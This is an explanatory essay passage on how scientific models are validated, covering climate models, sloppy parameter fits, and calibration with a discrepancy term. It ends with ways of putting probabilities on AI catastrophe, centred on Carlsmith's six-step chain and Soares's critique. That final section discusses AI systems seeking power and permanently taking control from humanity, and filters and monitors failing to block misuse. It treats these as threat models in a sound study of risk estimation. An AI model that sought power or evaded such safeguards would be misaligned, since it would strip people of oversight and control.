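A test that meets all three conditions is hard to find. The recent rise in global temperature is closely related to future warming, but modellers know it well and may have tuned their models to it. Older or more obscure records are less likely to have influenced the tuning, but they are often less accurate and may be less closely related to future warming.

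### What physics and tests of single processes add

Bokulich and Oreskes distinguish process models, which represent the mechanisms at work, from black-box models, which only fit a relationship to data. Horton's laws are a black-box model that predicts how many streams of each size a river network will have. Robert Horton found the pattern in 1945 by measuring river basins. The model can be useful for prediction, but it doesn't explain why the pattern holds, so it gives little indication of where the pattern will fail.

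A line fitted to a century of global temperatures has the same weakness. It may predict the next decade well if emissions keep growing as before, but it gives no reason to expect any particular temperature if emissions stop. A climate model does give a reason, because it calculates how greenhouse gases affect the flow of energy. Its core equations express Newton's laws of motion, the conservation of mass and the effect of heating on air. Scientists have tested these laws in many other settings, and nobody adjusted them to fit the temperature record.

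The formulas for clouds and rain are less well established, so modellers test them separately. *Verification and Validation of Earth System Models* (Easterbrook, 2010) describes a sequence of such tests. In one, modellers simulate a single vertical column of air, take the conditions at its sides from observations, and check what the formulas produce inside it. In another, they run the atmosphere alone with fixed sea surface temperatures, so that errors in the simulated ocean can't hide errors in the atmosphere. They can also start the full model from an observed state, run it for one to five days, and repeat this about 60 times to compare alternative formulas. A record of global warming provides only a few independent tests, but short runs and local measurements can provide many, often of the same processes that will affect future warming.

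Tests of this kind are better at exposing an inadequate model than at showing that a model is adequate. Parker gives the example of a model whose ocean has no currents. Its design alone is enough to reject it for studying how currents will change. But a model with good currents may still fail because of its clouds, and a formula that works for today's clouds may not work in warmer air. A large error in one component may not count against the whole model if the modellers expect another component to offset it. The result of a component test therefore means little until the evaluator has decided whether the model is supposed to succeed by keeping each error small or by having the errors cancel.

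### Weisberg's account of idealised models

Michael Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* (2018) discusses two models that were not intended to be realistic. Both were built to explain why the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe formed a patchwork of trees of different ages and species. The simpler one, by Christian Wissel, divides the forest into squares that pass from open ground through birch and mixed woodland to mature beech. When an old beech falls, its neighbour to the north is suddenly exposed to the sun and often dies too. This effect is enough to turn a random arrangement of squares into patches. A later model, called BEFORE, adds four layers of height and occasional storms that topple the tallest trees.

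Neither model is close to a true description of a forest. According to Weisberg, a scientist can confirm a hypothesis of the form "this model is similar to this target, for this purpose, to this degree". The scientist lists the relevant features of the model and the forest, including patterns and causes, and gives each a weight that reflects the purpose. The degree of similarity is roughly the weight of their shared features divided by the weight of all the listed features.

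Suppose an ecologist gives patchiness a weight of 2, and height layers and storm damage a weight of 1 each. Wissel's model has only patchiness and scores 2/4, or 0.5, while BEFORE has all three features and scores 1. If the ecologist only wants to know how patches could arise, patchiness is the only feature on the list and both models score 1.

Similarity alone doesn't justify trusting a particular result. In BEFORE, the forest takes about a century to lose all trace of an extreme storm, but this figure might come from one of the model's simplifications. Weisberg adds a second step, robustness analysis, in which the modeller changes the parameters, the causes included or the mathematical form, and checks whether the result still holds. BEFORE's makers varied 14 of its 16 parameters. Some well-known results do not hold under such changes. In a classic predator-prey model, the two populations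 rise and fall endlessly, but these cycles die away once the modeller adds a limit on population size.

Weisberg's score makes explicit what scientists claim when they call an unrealistic model good, and it shows where two models differ. But it depends heavily on the weights. For a prediction, the heaviest weights should go to whatever controls the predicted quantity. Weisberg says that established theory can supply these weights for the atmosphere, but that in much of biology and social science researchers have to discover them as they go. Robustness also has limits, since a result can survive every change the modeller tries only because all the versions share the same mistake.

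### When the future is unlike anything on record

The main objection to this view is that the most important purposes concern conditions nobody has observed. A model that performs well in today's climate may perform badly in one with twice the carbon dioxide, and no test available now can show directly whether it will. Researchers sometimes treat a run of one model as reality and check whether a method based on the other models can predict its future. But *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) reports that critics say all the models share limitations, and that success in such a test therefore justifies only limited confidence. Katzav later concluded that adequacy for purpose was too demanding a standard for climate models, and that scientists should ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities.

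The best reply is that conditions will change much more than the processes at work. Carbon dioxide will absorb heat radiation in 2060 as it does now, and water will evaporate by the same physics. Gramelsberger and colleagues concede that we can be more confident that a model's equations roughly capture the processes driving the system when the model succeeds across a wider range of cases. A test of how well a model captures those processes today is therefore some evidence about how well it will predict the future.

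This reply works only if scientists know which processes control the quantity they want to predict, and those processes remain the important ones under the new conditions. At Yucca Mountain, early analysts tested their estimates against the wetness of the rock but misunderstood how water moved through it. Formulas fitted to present conditions must also remain accurate enough outside them, and any errors that cancel today must continue to cancel.

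These requirements are easier to meet for global temperature than for rain in the valley, because scientists understand the planet's energy balance much better than how storm tracks will shift. Even for temperature, there is a large gap in their understanding of clouds. Winsberg and Harvard say that many climate scientists would accept the models, together with other evidence, as adequate for estimating how much doubled carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet, to within a range about 3 °C wide. Some would hesitate to say this of the models alone.

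When the evidence falls short, Parker advises looking for an easier purpose that is still useful. She recasts Katzav's proposal this way, changing the purpose from predicting the climate to revealing how it might change. But achieving the easier purpose may not answer the user's question. Engineers who learn that winter rainfall could plausibly rise or fall by a fifth still don't know how large to make the reservoir, although they may decide to build one they can enlarge later.

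Parker also discusses a model that Dutch researchers built to compare flood and water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. Ranking policies is easier than predicting floods, because an error that affects every policy equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The researchers checked that the model put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds for serious damage, and that changes to the dikes reduced flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible. They concluded that the model was adequate but, as Parker notes, did not explain why these checks were enough. The experts also based their judgments on the river's past behavior, while the model was meant for a climate that will have changed by an unknown amount.

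## The view that predictions can be reliable when parameters are not

Oreskes and colleagues treated non-uniqueness as a weakness because nobody can tell which of the parameter settings that fit the data is right. James Sethna, a physicist at Cornell University, and his colleagues have argued that for many purposes nobody needs to know. If all the settings that fit the data give nearly the same prediction, a modeller can trust it without knowing the parameters. Their work explains when the predictions agree and shows when they don't.

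### Two decaying substances

Suppose that two substances decay side by side, each starting from an amount of 1, and that an instrument measures only their total. If a and b are the decay rates, then at time t

total = e^(−at) + e^(−bt)

Here are the totals for two settings of the rates, and the amount that would be left if somebody took away the faster-decaying substance at the start. (In the second setting the two rates are equal, so it doesn't matter which one goes.)

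| Time | Total, rates 0.9 and 1.1 | Total, rates 1.0 and 1.0 | Slower one alone, rate 0.9 | Slower one alone, rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.736 | 0.407 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.276 | 0.271 | 0.165 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.050 |

The two totals never differ by more than 0.006, so they would be hard to distinguish with an instrument that has errors of 0.02. Either setting works for predicting the total. But fitting the total does not make predictions about the slower substance alone reliable. At time 3, one setting gives 0.067 for that substance and the other gives 0.050, a difference of about a third.

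The totals agree because lowering one rate makes up for raising the other. Raising both rates from 1.0 to 1.1 changes the total by up to 0.07, about thirteen times as much, because the two changes no longer cancel. The measurements therefore constrain the average of the two rates fairly tightly but barely constrain their difference. Sethna's group calls tightly constrained combinations of parameters "stiff" and barely constrained ones "sloppy". The aerosol example has the same form, and removing the aerosols is like removing the faster substance.

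### The mathematics of sloppiness

To measure how stiff or sloppy a combination is, we need a number for how badly a setting fits. The usual choice is the squared-error cost:

cost = ½ × sum over all data points of ((prediction − observation) / measurement error)²

Near the best fit, a plot of the cost against the parameters looks like the bottom of a bowl. The matrix of second derivatives of the cost, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. Its eigenvectors are the directions of the bowl's long and short axes, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. Moving a distance d from the best fit along an axis with eigenvalue λ raises the cost by about ½λd². The distance the parameters can move along that axis before the cost rises by a given amount is therefore proportional to 1/√λ.

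For the two substances, with true rates of 0.9 and 1.1, continuous measurement and all errors set to 1, the matrix is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| b | 0.250 | 0.188 |

Its eigenvalues are 0.527 and 0.0036. The first is about 145 times the second, so the oval of settings that fit about equally well is roughly 12 times (the square root of 145) as long as it is wide. Along the oval's length, one rate rises as the other falls.

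Large models often have eigenvalues that differ by a factor of a million or more, so the modeller can move a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest for the same loss of fit. Sethna's group usually works with the logarithms of the parameters, so that a step means a percentage change. Otherwise, switching one parameter from seconds to milliseconds would change the eigenvalues without changing any prediction. On this scale, if a 1% change in the stiffest direction noticeably worsens the fit, a change by a factor of about 20,000 in the sloppiest direction would worsen it equally. The bowl is only an approximation over that distance, but extensive sampling of one large model showed the same general pattern.

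Not all models are like this. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of fitting a plane to data, where all the eigenvalues are roughly the same size.

### The survey of seventeen models

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) tested how common the pattern is by examining 17 published models of processes in living cells, such as daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling. The models had between about ten and more than 200 parameters. For each model, they calculated how much the output changed as the parameters moved away from their published values. In all but one, the eigenvalues spanned more than a factor of a million. They were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating the important combinations from the unimportant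 ones. The stiff combinations usually mixed many parameters, so a modeller could rarely focus on a few important parameters and ignore the rest.

More data of the same kind would not have helped much. According to a calculation in the survey, even if each model were exactly right and researchers had 100 measurements for every parameter, each with a 10% error, many parameters in most of the models would still have been uncertain by more than 100%.

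The evidence about predictions comes from only one of the 17, Kevin Brown and colleagues' model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. They fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The plausible range for every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50, but the model gave usefully narrow predictions of what would happen when experimenters interfered with the cells, and experiments confirmed some of those predictions.

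The survey found sloppiness in all 17 models, which makes well-constrained and valid predictions possible but does not show that the predictions are right. People sometimes credit the survey with more. *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism*, a recent paper on yeast cells whose model also has many unknown parameters, cites the survey as having found well-constrained and valid predictions in all 17.

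Brown's group reported the spread of predictions from many acceptable settings, with better fits appearing more often, much as Beven does with river models. Gutenkunst and his co-authors wrote that a prediction from a single best fit has little value. A narrow spread makes the model easier to refute, since a measurement outside it suggests that one of the model's assumptions is wrong. Calculating the spread from the bowl approximation is quicker but can mislead. In one case it gave a range so wide that a measured activity of three quarters at eight minutes would have seemed compatible with the model, although the full calculation ruled it out.

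### Measuring the parameters one at a time

An alternative to fitting the parameters is to measure each one directly. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated what this would require for one prediction of the growth-factor model, the activity of a protein called ERK when a drug blocks one branch of the network. The prediction depends on 24 of the 48 parameters. To make it about as precise as the fit did, experimenters would have to measure all 24 to within about 25%, and even one such measurement in a living cell would have been difficult at the time.

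They then supposed that experimenters measured 23 of the parameters this well but could only narrow the last to a 1,000-fold range. Every parameter was still known more precisely than from the original fit, but the prediction became too wide to be useful. The same thing happened for about 18 of the 24 parameters when each was the imprecise one. When researchers fit all the parameters together, the errors are correlated in a way that leaves the output nearly unchanged, but errors in separate measurements are not.

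An analyst who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying three probabilities has no past catastrophes to fit the product to, so the errors in the three probabilities need not cancel. If the analyst knows that two of them are 0.3 but can place the third only between 0.001 and 1, the product could be anything from 0.009% to 9%.

### Why a few combinations can be enough

Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, argue that sloppiness is a large part of why science works at all. The molecules of a liquid have many properties, but over distances and times that are large by molecular standards, the liquid's flow depends only on its viscosity and density. Similarly, particles that hop at random by different rules spread out in the same way after many hops if the average hop and the variation between hops are the same.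 A physicist who measures how quickly ink spreads in water can predict how it will spread next time without knowing the shape of a water molecule.

Transtrum's group also describes a method for removing sloppy parameter combinations from a model one by one. It cut the growth-factor model from 48 parameters and 29 equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations. The smaller model fits the same data and makes the same predictions, and one of its 12 parameters combines seven of the original ones. Bed roughness in a river model is a similar kind of combined parameter. The group thinks modellers should expect parameters to absorb missing processes, and sees no reason to criticize a model for this as long as its predictions hold.

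The group states that the predictions hold only if they depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data. In practice this usually means predicting something between, or close to, things that researchers have already measured. The growth-factor model could predict the effect of blocking part of the network partly because some of the experiments it was based on had also disabled parts of the network. Measuring the slower substance on its own even once would have made the two decay rates much easier to tell apart.

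It can be hard to know whether the condition holds. A modeller can check whether the settings that fit give similar values for a new prediction. If the values differ, as they do when the two decay settings are used to predict the slower substance, that is a warning. If the values are similar, the prediction may still be wrong, because they all come from the same equations. Gutenkunst and colleagues set aside errors in the equations to concentrate on the parameters.

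### Sloppy does not mean unidentifiable

*Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) showed that researchers can sometimes estimate the parameters of a sloppy model, although some readers of this work concluded that they never can. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect measurements, continuous and free of error, would determine its value. It is practically identifiable if the measurements researchers actually have determine it closely enough to be useful. Sloppiness instead describes how much better the data determine some combinations of parameters than others. If the data are good enough, even the worst-determined combination may be known well.

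Chis and colleagues found that all six sloppy models they examined, including the 48-parameter growth-factor model, were at least locally structurally identifiable. "Locally" means that no nearby setting gives exactly the same output, though a more distant one might. For example, swapping the two decay rates, 0.9 and 1.1, gives exactly the same total, but no other pair of rates does. With an instrument whose errors were 0.0001, one could therefore determine the two values, but not which substance each belongs to.

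In other models no instrument would help. Monsalve-Bravo, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations*, discuss the standard equation for the speed of a reaction that an enzyme drives:

speed = k × E × S / (K + S)

Here S is the concentration of the substance the enzyme acts on, E is the amount of enzyme, k is how fast each enzyme molecule works, and K sets the concentration at which the reaction approaches its top speed. Because k and E appear only as a product, measurements of the reaction's speed cannot determine them separately. The same is true of sensitivity and aerosol cooling in the first aerosol example.

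Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues also show how a modeller can mistake an assumption for a finding. They simulated measurements at high concentrations, where K makes almost no difference to the speed, and combined them with a confident but badly wrong prior, which is what the modeller assumes about K before seeing the data. K was then the most tightly determined quantity, although the data held almost no information about it. They recommend calculating the stiff combinations twice, once from the data and the prior together and once with the effect of the prior removed. This matters most when data are scarce and experts supply many of the numbers.

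### Better parameters and worse predictions

If a sloppy model can be identifiable, the right experiments could determine its parameters. A team led by Joshua Apgar searched more than 160,000 possible experiments on the growth-factor network and picked five that together should determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) examines what would happen if someone carried out those five experiments.

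In place of real cells, they used a more detailed model with 70 parameters. They simulated the five experiments with it and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. With 7,000 data points, a good model would have had a sum of squared errors of about 7,000. The actual sum was typically over 100,000 and never below 96,000. The fit still appeared to fix the parameters to within about 40%, a great improvement on factors of 50 to a million. But the model's errors were almost four times as large as the measurement errors, and the uncertainty in its predictions covered nearly the whole range of possible outcomes.

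The 48-parameter model simplifies each reaction. This mattered little in the original experiments, because the loosely constrained parameters could compensate. Apgar's five experiments differed from one another as much as possible to determine every parameter. They also exposed the effects of what the simplification leaves out, and no single set of parameter values could compensate for those effects in all five at once.

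White's group found the same thing with real data on how well mouse intestinal cells survive radiation. Survival depends on whether a large dose comes before or after a small one, and a six-parameter model of DNA repair, fitted to 19 experiments, could explain the difference. The group then chose further experiments to estimate the parameters more precisely. When the model was fitted to all 35 experiments, it no longer reproduced the difference, and its estimated error had grown from about three quarters of the measurement error to twice that error.

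We can't tell from one simulated case and one real one how often this happens. The new experiments were still useful, because they showed that both models were missing something. But a modeller who only wants to predict the effect of doses like those in the first 19 experiments would do better with the earlier fit, even though its parameters are less certain. This agrees with Parker's view that a model can be adequate for one purpose and fail at another. White and colleagues suggest choosing experiments whose results depend on the same combinations of parameters as the intended prediction, instead of trying to estimate every parameter precisely.

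### What a good fit says about mechanism

In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) accept that sloppy models can predict well. But they point out that if the output barely changes when most of the parameters change, matching the output gives little evidence about those parameters, or about whether the processes they describe are the ones at work in the cell.

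Gelens and colleagues compared two models of the cycle of cell division in frog embryos. One has 13 parameters and represents the chemical reactions in some detail. The other has three, and replaces most of the reactions with a measured curve showing how one protein's activity switches on as another's rises. Both produce a cycle of the right length, about 40 minutes. The researchers then varied the rates at which the cell makes and destroys a key protein. For about 85% of the pairs of rates they tried, they could make the detailed model match the length of the cycle by adjusting its 11 other parameters. The small model matched it for only about 2%. A match therefore narrows down the two rates in the small model, but hardly at all in the detailed one.

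The comparison looks unfair because only the small model used the measured curve. Gelens and colleagues reply, correctly, that fitting the detailed model to the curve would not determine its 11 internal parameters, since many combinations of them produce the same curve. But once the curve was fixed, the length of the cycle would probably narrow down the two rates in the detailed model too, so part of the gap between 85% and 2% must come from the extra measurement. The researchers' broader point still holds, because matching the length of the cycle alone revealed so little about the detailed model.

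A forecaster may not care which mechanism is right, but someone who wants to predict the effect of removing part of the system usually has to care.

### Adding a term for the model's own error

All of this analysis of parameters takes the model's equations as given. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to calibrate a model while admitting that its equations are wrong. They wrote

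observation = model(parameters, conditions) + discrepancy(conditions) + noise

The discrepancy is the model's structural error under the given conditions. Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise, which changes from one measurement to the next, but not the discrepancy, which stays the same. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) calls this approach perhaps the most widely cited explicit treatment of model error.

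Nobody knows the discrepancy in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, which assigns probabilities to whole curves. The modeller states roughly how large the discrepancy is likely to be and how smoothly it varies. A gap between model and data under one set of conditions then implies a similar gap under nearby conditions, but provides little or no information about the gap under distant ones.

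Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, showed with a very simple example what happens if a modeller leaves the term out. A machine turns effort into work. At low effort it produces 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction takes a growing share:

reality: work = 0.65 × effort / (1 + 0.05 × effort)

model: work = efficiency × effort

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, describes a modeller estimating the efficiency, whose true value is 0.65. When efforts range from 0.1 to 4, 11 observations give an estimate of 0.562 (standard error 0.029), and 91 give 0.571 (standard error 0.012), which is more than six standard errors below the true value. With unlimited data the estimate settles at 0.565 and the stated uncertainty disappears, so more data make the modeller more certain of a wrong number. If the efforts range from 2 to 6 instead,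 the estimate settles at 0.529, so a modeller who tried both ranges would see that something was wrong.

A second example in O'Hagan's slides shows that good parameter estimates and good predictions do not always go together. An object in a hot liquid warms up and then cools as the liquid cools, but the model uses the wrong formula for the cooling. Each row of the table comes from a fit to 91 observations without a discrepancy term, and the standard errors follow the ± sign.

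| Period observed | Initial heating rate (true value 10) | Peak temperature (true value 12.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.6 ± 0.1 | 19.4 ± 1.6 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.1 ± 0.1 | 14.8 ± 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.8 ± 0.2 | 11.9 ± 0.1 |

The true peak comes at time 2.2. Fitting the model to observations that stop at time 1 gives nearly the right heating rate but a peak that is far too high. If the observations run past the peak, the predicted peak is within 3% of the true value, but the heating rate is wrong by more than a quarter. Sethna's group would expect this, since the last fit included data on the peak itself. The stated errors are still too small in every row, because they were calculated as if the model were right.

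Adding a discrepancy term to the model of the machine partly solves these problems. The range for the efficiency becomes much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value as data accumulate, though in O'Hagan's example it still excluded the true value of 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more observations. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, likewise describe the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for prediction.

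The parameters remain uncertain because the data determine only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy. At an effort of 2, the machine produces 1.18 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12 gives this result, as does an efficiency of 0.5 with a discrepancy of +0.18. Every efficiency can be paired with a discrepancy curve that makes the sum match reality perfectly, so even with unlimited data, the choice of efficiency would depend on the prior.

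Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they gave the discrepancy a realistic prior. They knew that friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort rises, so they required the discrepancy to start at zero and then slope downwards. Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, a teaching example, shows the same thing with a ball falling from a 60-metre tower. With a generic discrepancy term, the model predicts the fall well at times for which there are data, but a better-informed term is needed to estimate the strength of gravity reliably. Data on several outputs, or from several operating conditions, can also help to separate the parameters from the discrepancy, according to *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*.

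Extrapolation is harder still. At an effort of 6, beyond the data, the machine produces 3.0 units of work. The model predicts 3.4 with the fitted efficiency of 0.565 and 3.9 with the true efficiency of 0.65, so putting the correct parameter into the wrong model makes this prediction worse. A generic discrepancy term helps little here, because it fades back towards zero away from the data. That leaves the faulty model's prediction largely uncorrected, with a wide uncertainty range that O'Hagan warns may still be too narrow. To do better, the modeller has to know how quickly the losses grow at efforts nobody has tried, and a modeller who knew that could have included friction in the model from the start.

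## The view that unprecedented catastrophes should be given probabilities

All the models described so far could be compared with at least some record, but no record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. Many of the people who study risks from AI think analysts should still state a probability for such an event and show how they reached it. The next section covers the argument that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide AI policy.

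### Why state a number at all

The first argument is that people already assume probabilities when they make decisions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) wrote that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when nobody has made a forecast. For example, if a government decides that it isn't worth spending $1 billion to halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it is acting as if that chance is below 0.2%, even if its officials would never state a probability. At 0.2%, halving the chance would reduce the expected loss by $1 billion, which is what the measure costs.

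This argument is weaker than it looks, because the officials only need to know whether the chance is above or below 0.2%, and they may have refused for another reason, such as doubting that the measure would work. But it does show that declining to give a number is not a neutral choice.

Words such as "significant" or "unlikely" are also a poor substitute for numbers, because people understand them so differently. When 23 NATO officers assigned numbers to phrases of this kind, their answers for the same phrase varied widely. Numbers are also easier to criticise, because readers can check them for contradictions that they couldn't detect if a risk were only called "remote". For example, an analyst might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She might also think that there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid, and that such an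 attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in a hundred thousand, ten times her original estimate.

Giving a probability also lets people see when a forecast changes. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, at 45% in late January and at 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Unlike forecasters of AI catastrophe, though, they had satellite pictures and a long history of wars to go on, and they learned within weeks what happened.

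### Trees and networks

The third argument is that splitting a scenario into steps shows where people disagree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways to do this.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose somebody tries to get dangerous instructions from an AI system. A filter may block the request, and if it doesn't, a monitor may alert the company's staff. The analyst gives each branch a probability and multiplies along the path that ends in harm. If the filter fails 30% of the time, and the monitor fails in 30% of those cases, both fail 9% of the time.

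A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. It uses AND to join causes that must occur together and OR to join alternatives. If there is also a 1% chance that harm follows because somebody steals the AI model and runs it without safeguards, the total probability is 1 − (0.91 × 0.99), or 9.9%. Event trees and fault trees became the standard tools for estimating the risk of reactor accidents, and a later section compares such estimates with the accident record.

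Both calculations assumed that the safeguards fail independently. A Bayesian network doesn't need that assumption. It has arrows from causes to effects, and a probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Suppose that half of all companies are careful, and each of their safeguards fails 10% of the time, while the other half are careless, and each of theirs fails 50% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 30% of the time on average, but both fail 13% of the time (the average of 1% and 25%), instead of the 9% expected if failures were independent. The network can also be used to update these probabilities on new evidence. If the filter has failed, the company is probably careless, so the chance that the monitor fails too rises from 30% to 43%.

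This extra realism requires many more numbers. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to one another.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is a simple chain of probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys most of the value of humanity's future. He considered systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or hacking. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would help carry them out. Each probability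 in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
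| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calls these probabilities subjective and unstable. None is a measured frequency, but he gives reasons for each. He gave the second step a 20% chance of being false because many tasks that seem to need planning might not, in which case collections of specialised systems could do them. He expected an AI system's objectives to be very hard to control when developers select systems by their behaviour. But he put the third step at only 40% because developers would have decades to make progress and testing would probably reveal many problems before release. He also put the fifth step at 40%, partly because a $1 trillion loss, about six times the cost of Hurricane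 Katrina, is far from the end of human control. He expected that by then people would have seen smaller failures and might have responded to them. He admitted that he hadn't thought much about the sixth step.

Small changes to the steps' probabilities change the result a lot. If every probability is 10 points higher (the last can rise only to 100%), the product is 13%. If every probability is 10 points lower, it is 1.6%, about an eighth as much. Yet most people could not say whether their confidence in a claim like the third is 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got results from about 1% to 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

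In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he changed. If the first two steps were certain, the other four would give 9.9%, so greater confidence about how fast AI would progress could explain nearly all of the increase. But he may have become more worried about the later steps instead, which would matter much more to anyone deciding what to do. In 2025, Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. That estimate has no 2070 deadline or list of steps, so it isn't a straightforward update of the original.

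The steps did help to locate a disagreement. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the view that catastrophe is likely, went through a three-step version from Carlsmith's appendix. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave these numbers:

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
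| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Unsafe ones take power, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

The first step contributes little to the seventeenfold gap, and the last step contributes the most. The exchange between Soares and Carlsmith suggests why. Soares thinks the abilities that matter may arrive suddenly, because being 90% of the way to understanding a powerful technology doesn't give anyone 90% of its power. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and that it took time to get from there to crossing the Atlantic. If abilities grow gradually, people will see dangerous systems fail on a small scale first and can react. Much of Carlsmith's optimism about the later steps depends on this. Comparing only the overall estimates of 5% and 77% would not have revealed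 this disagreement about how suddenly abilities will arrive.

Some of the difference may be due to definitions, because Soares said he was using his own, broader idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

Soares thought that even 77% was probably too low, partly because of the method itself. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, and an analyst who never gives a step more than 90% will get at most 53% from six steps and 28% from twelve, whatever the evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, named this the multiple stage fallacy.

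People may also fail to fully imagine the earlier steps having happened. By the fifth step of Carlsmith's chain, AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage in a world where safe ones are much harder to build. Someone who pictures today's world when estimating the fifth step will give too low a probability.

Carlsmith discussed these problems in the report. His main reply was that using fewer steps can have the opposite fault of hiding how many things have to go wrong. Showing that one method is biased also doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes do require many conditions. The three-step version was partly meant as a check, and it gave nearly the same answer as the six-step version. But it isn't a strong check, because Carlsmith produced both sets of numbers and, as he said, had got used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

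The other objection is that a chain of steps covers only one route to catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which every condition must be true for the catastrophe to occur, with models in which any one of several conditions is enough. Carlsmith agreed that AI systems could take power even if some of his six steps were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. He therefore called his result a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. He also said he would be much less worried about the next fifty years if any of the steps turned out to be false, so he didn't think the missing routes added much.

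Estimates can be higher if the question is broader. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AI, assuming that people develop AI of roughly human ability or better by 2070. Including other kinds of catastrophe that involve AI raises the total to 12%. Carlsmith's 5% excludes catastrophes in which people use AI against one another, so it is consistent with these estimates but doesn't cover the whole risk.

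Some critics would ask what has to go right instead of what has to go wrong. Suppose that a good outcome requires three things, each with an 80% chance. The chance of all three happening is about 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of a bad outcome. An analyst could easily find those numbers as reasonable as Carlsmith's, though the two sets can't both be right. Carlsmith also wrote versions of his argument in positive terms, but they were the same steps with "not" in front of them, so they could not reveal this kind of conflict.

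The chain may also overstate the risk. Its result is a lower bound only if the probabilities in it are not too high, and Carlsmith gave two reasons to suspect that his might be. Detailed pictures of the future like his usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He tried to adjust for both, but had no way to measure how large the adjustments should be.

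### Averaging estimates that differ widely

So far each chain has had one number per step. A 2022 essay written for a contest on AI risk argued that using single numbers makes the risk look larger than it probably is. Its author, who had a background in health economics, surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. They gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's steps, reworded to assume that somebody builds the AI and to cover only the case where it escapes control. For each step, a computer then picked one person's answer at random. It multiplied these answers together and repeated the whole process 5,000 times.

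Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Most were small because a single low answer makes the whole product small. If one step has a probability of 10%, the product cannot exceed 10% even if all the others are certain. The author concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

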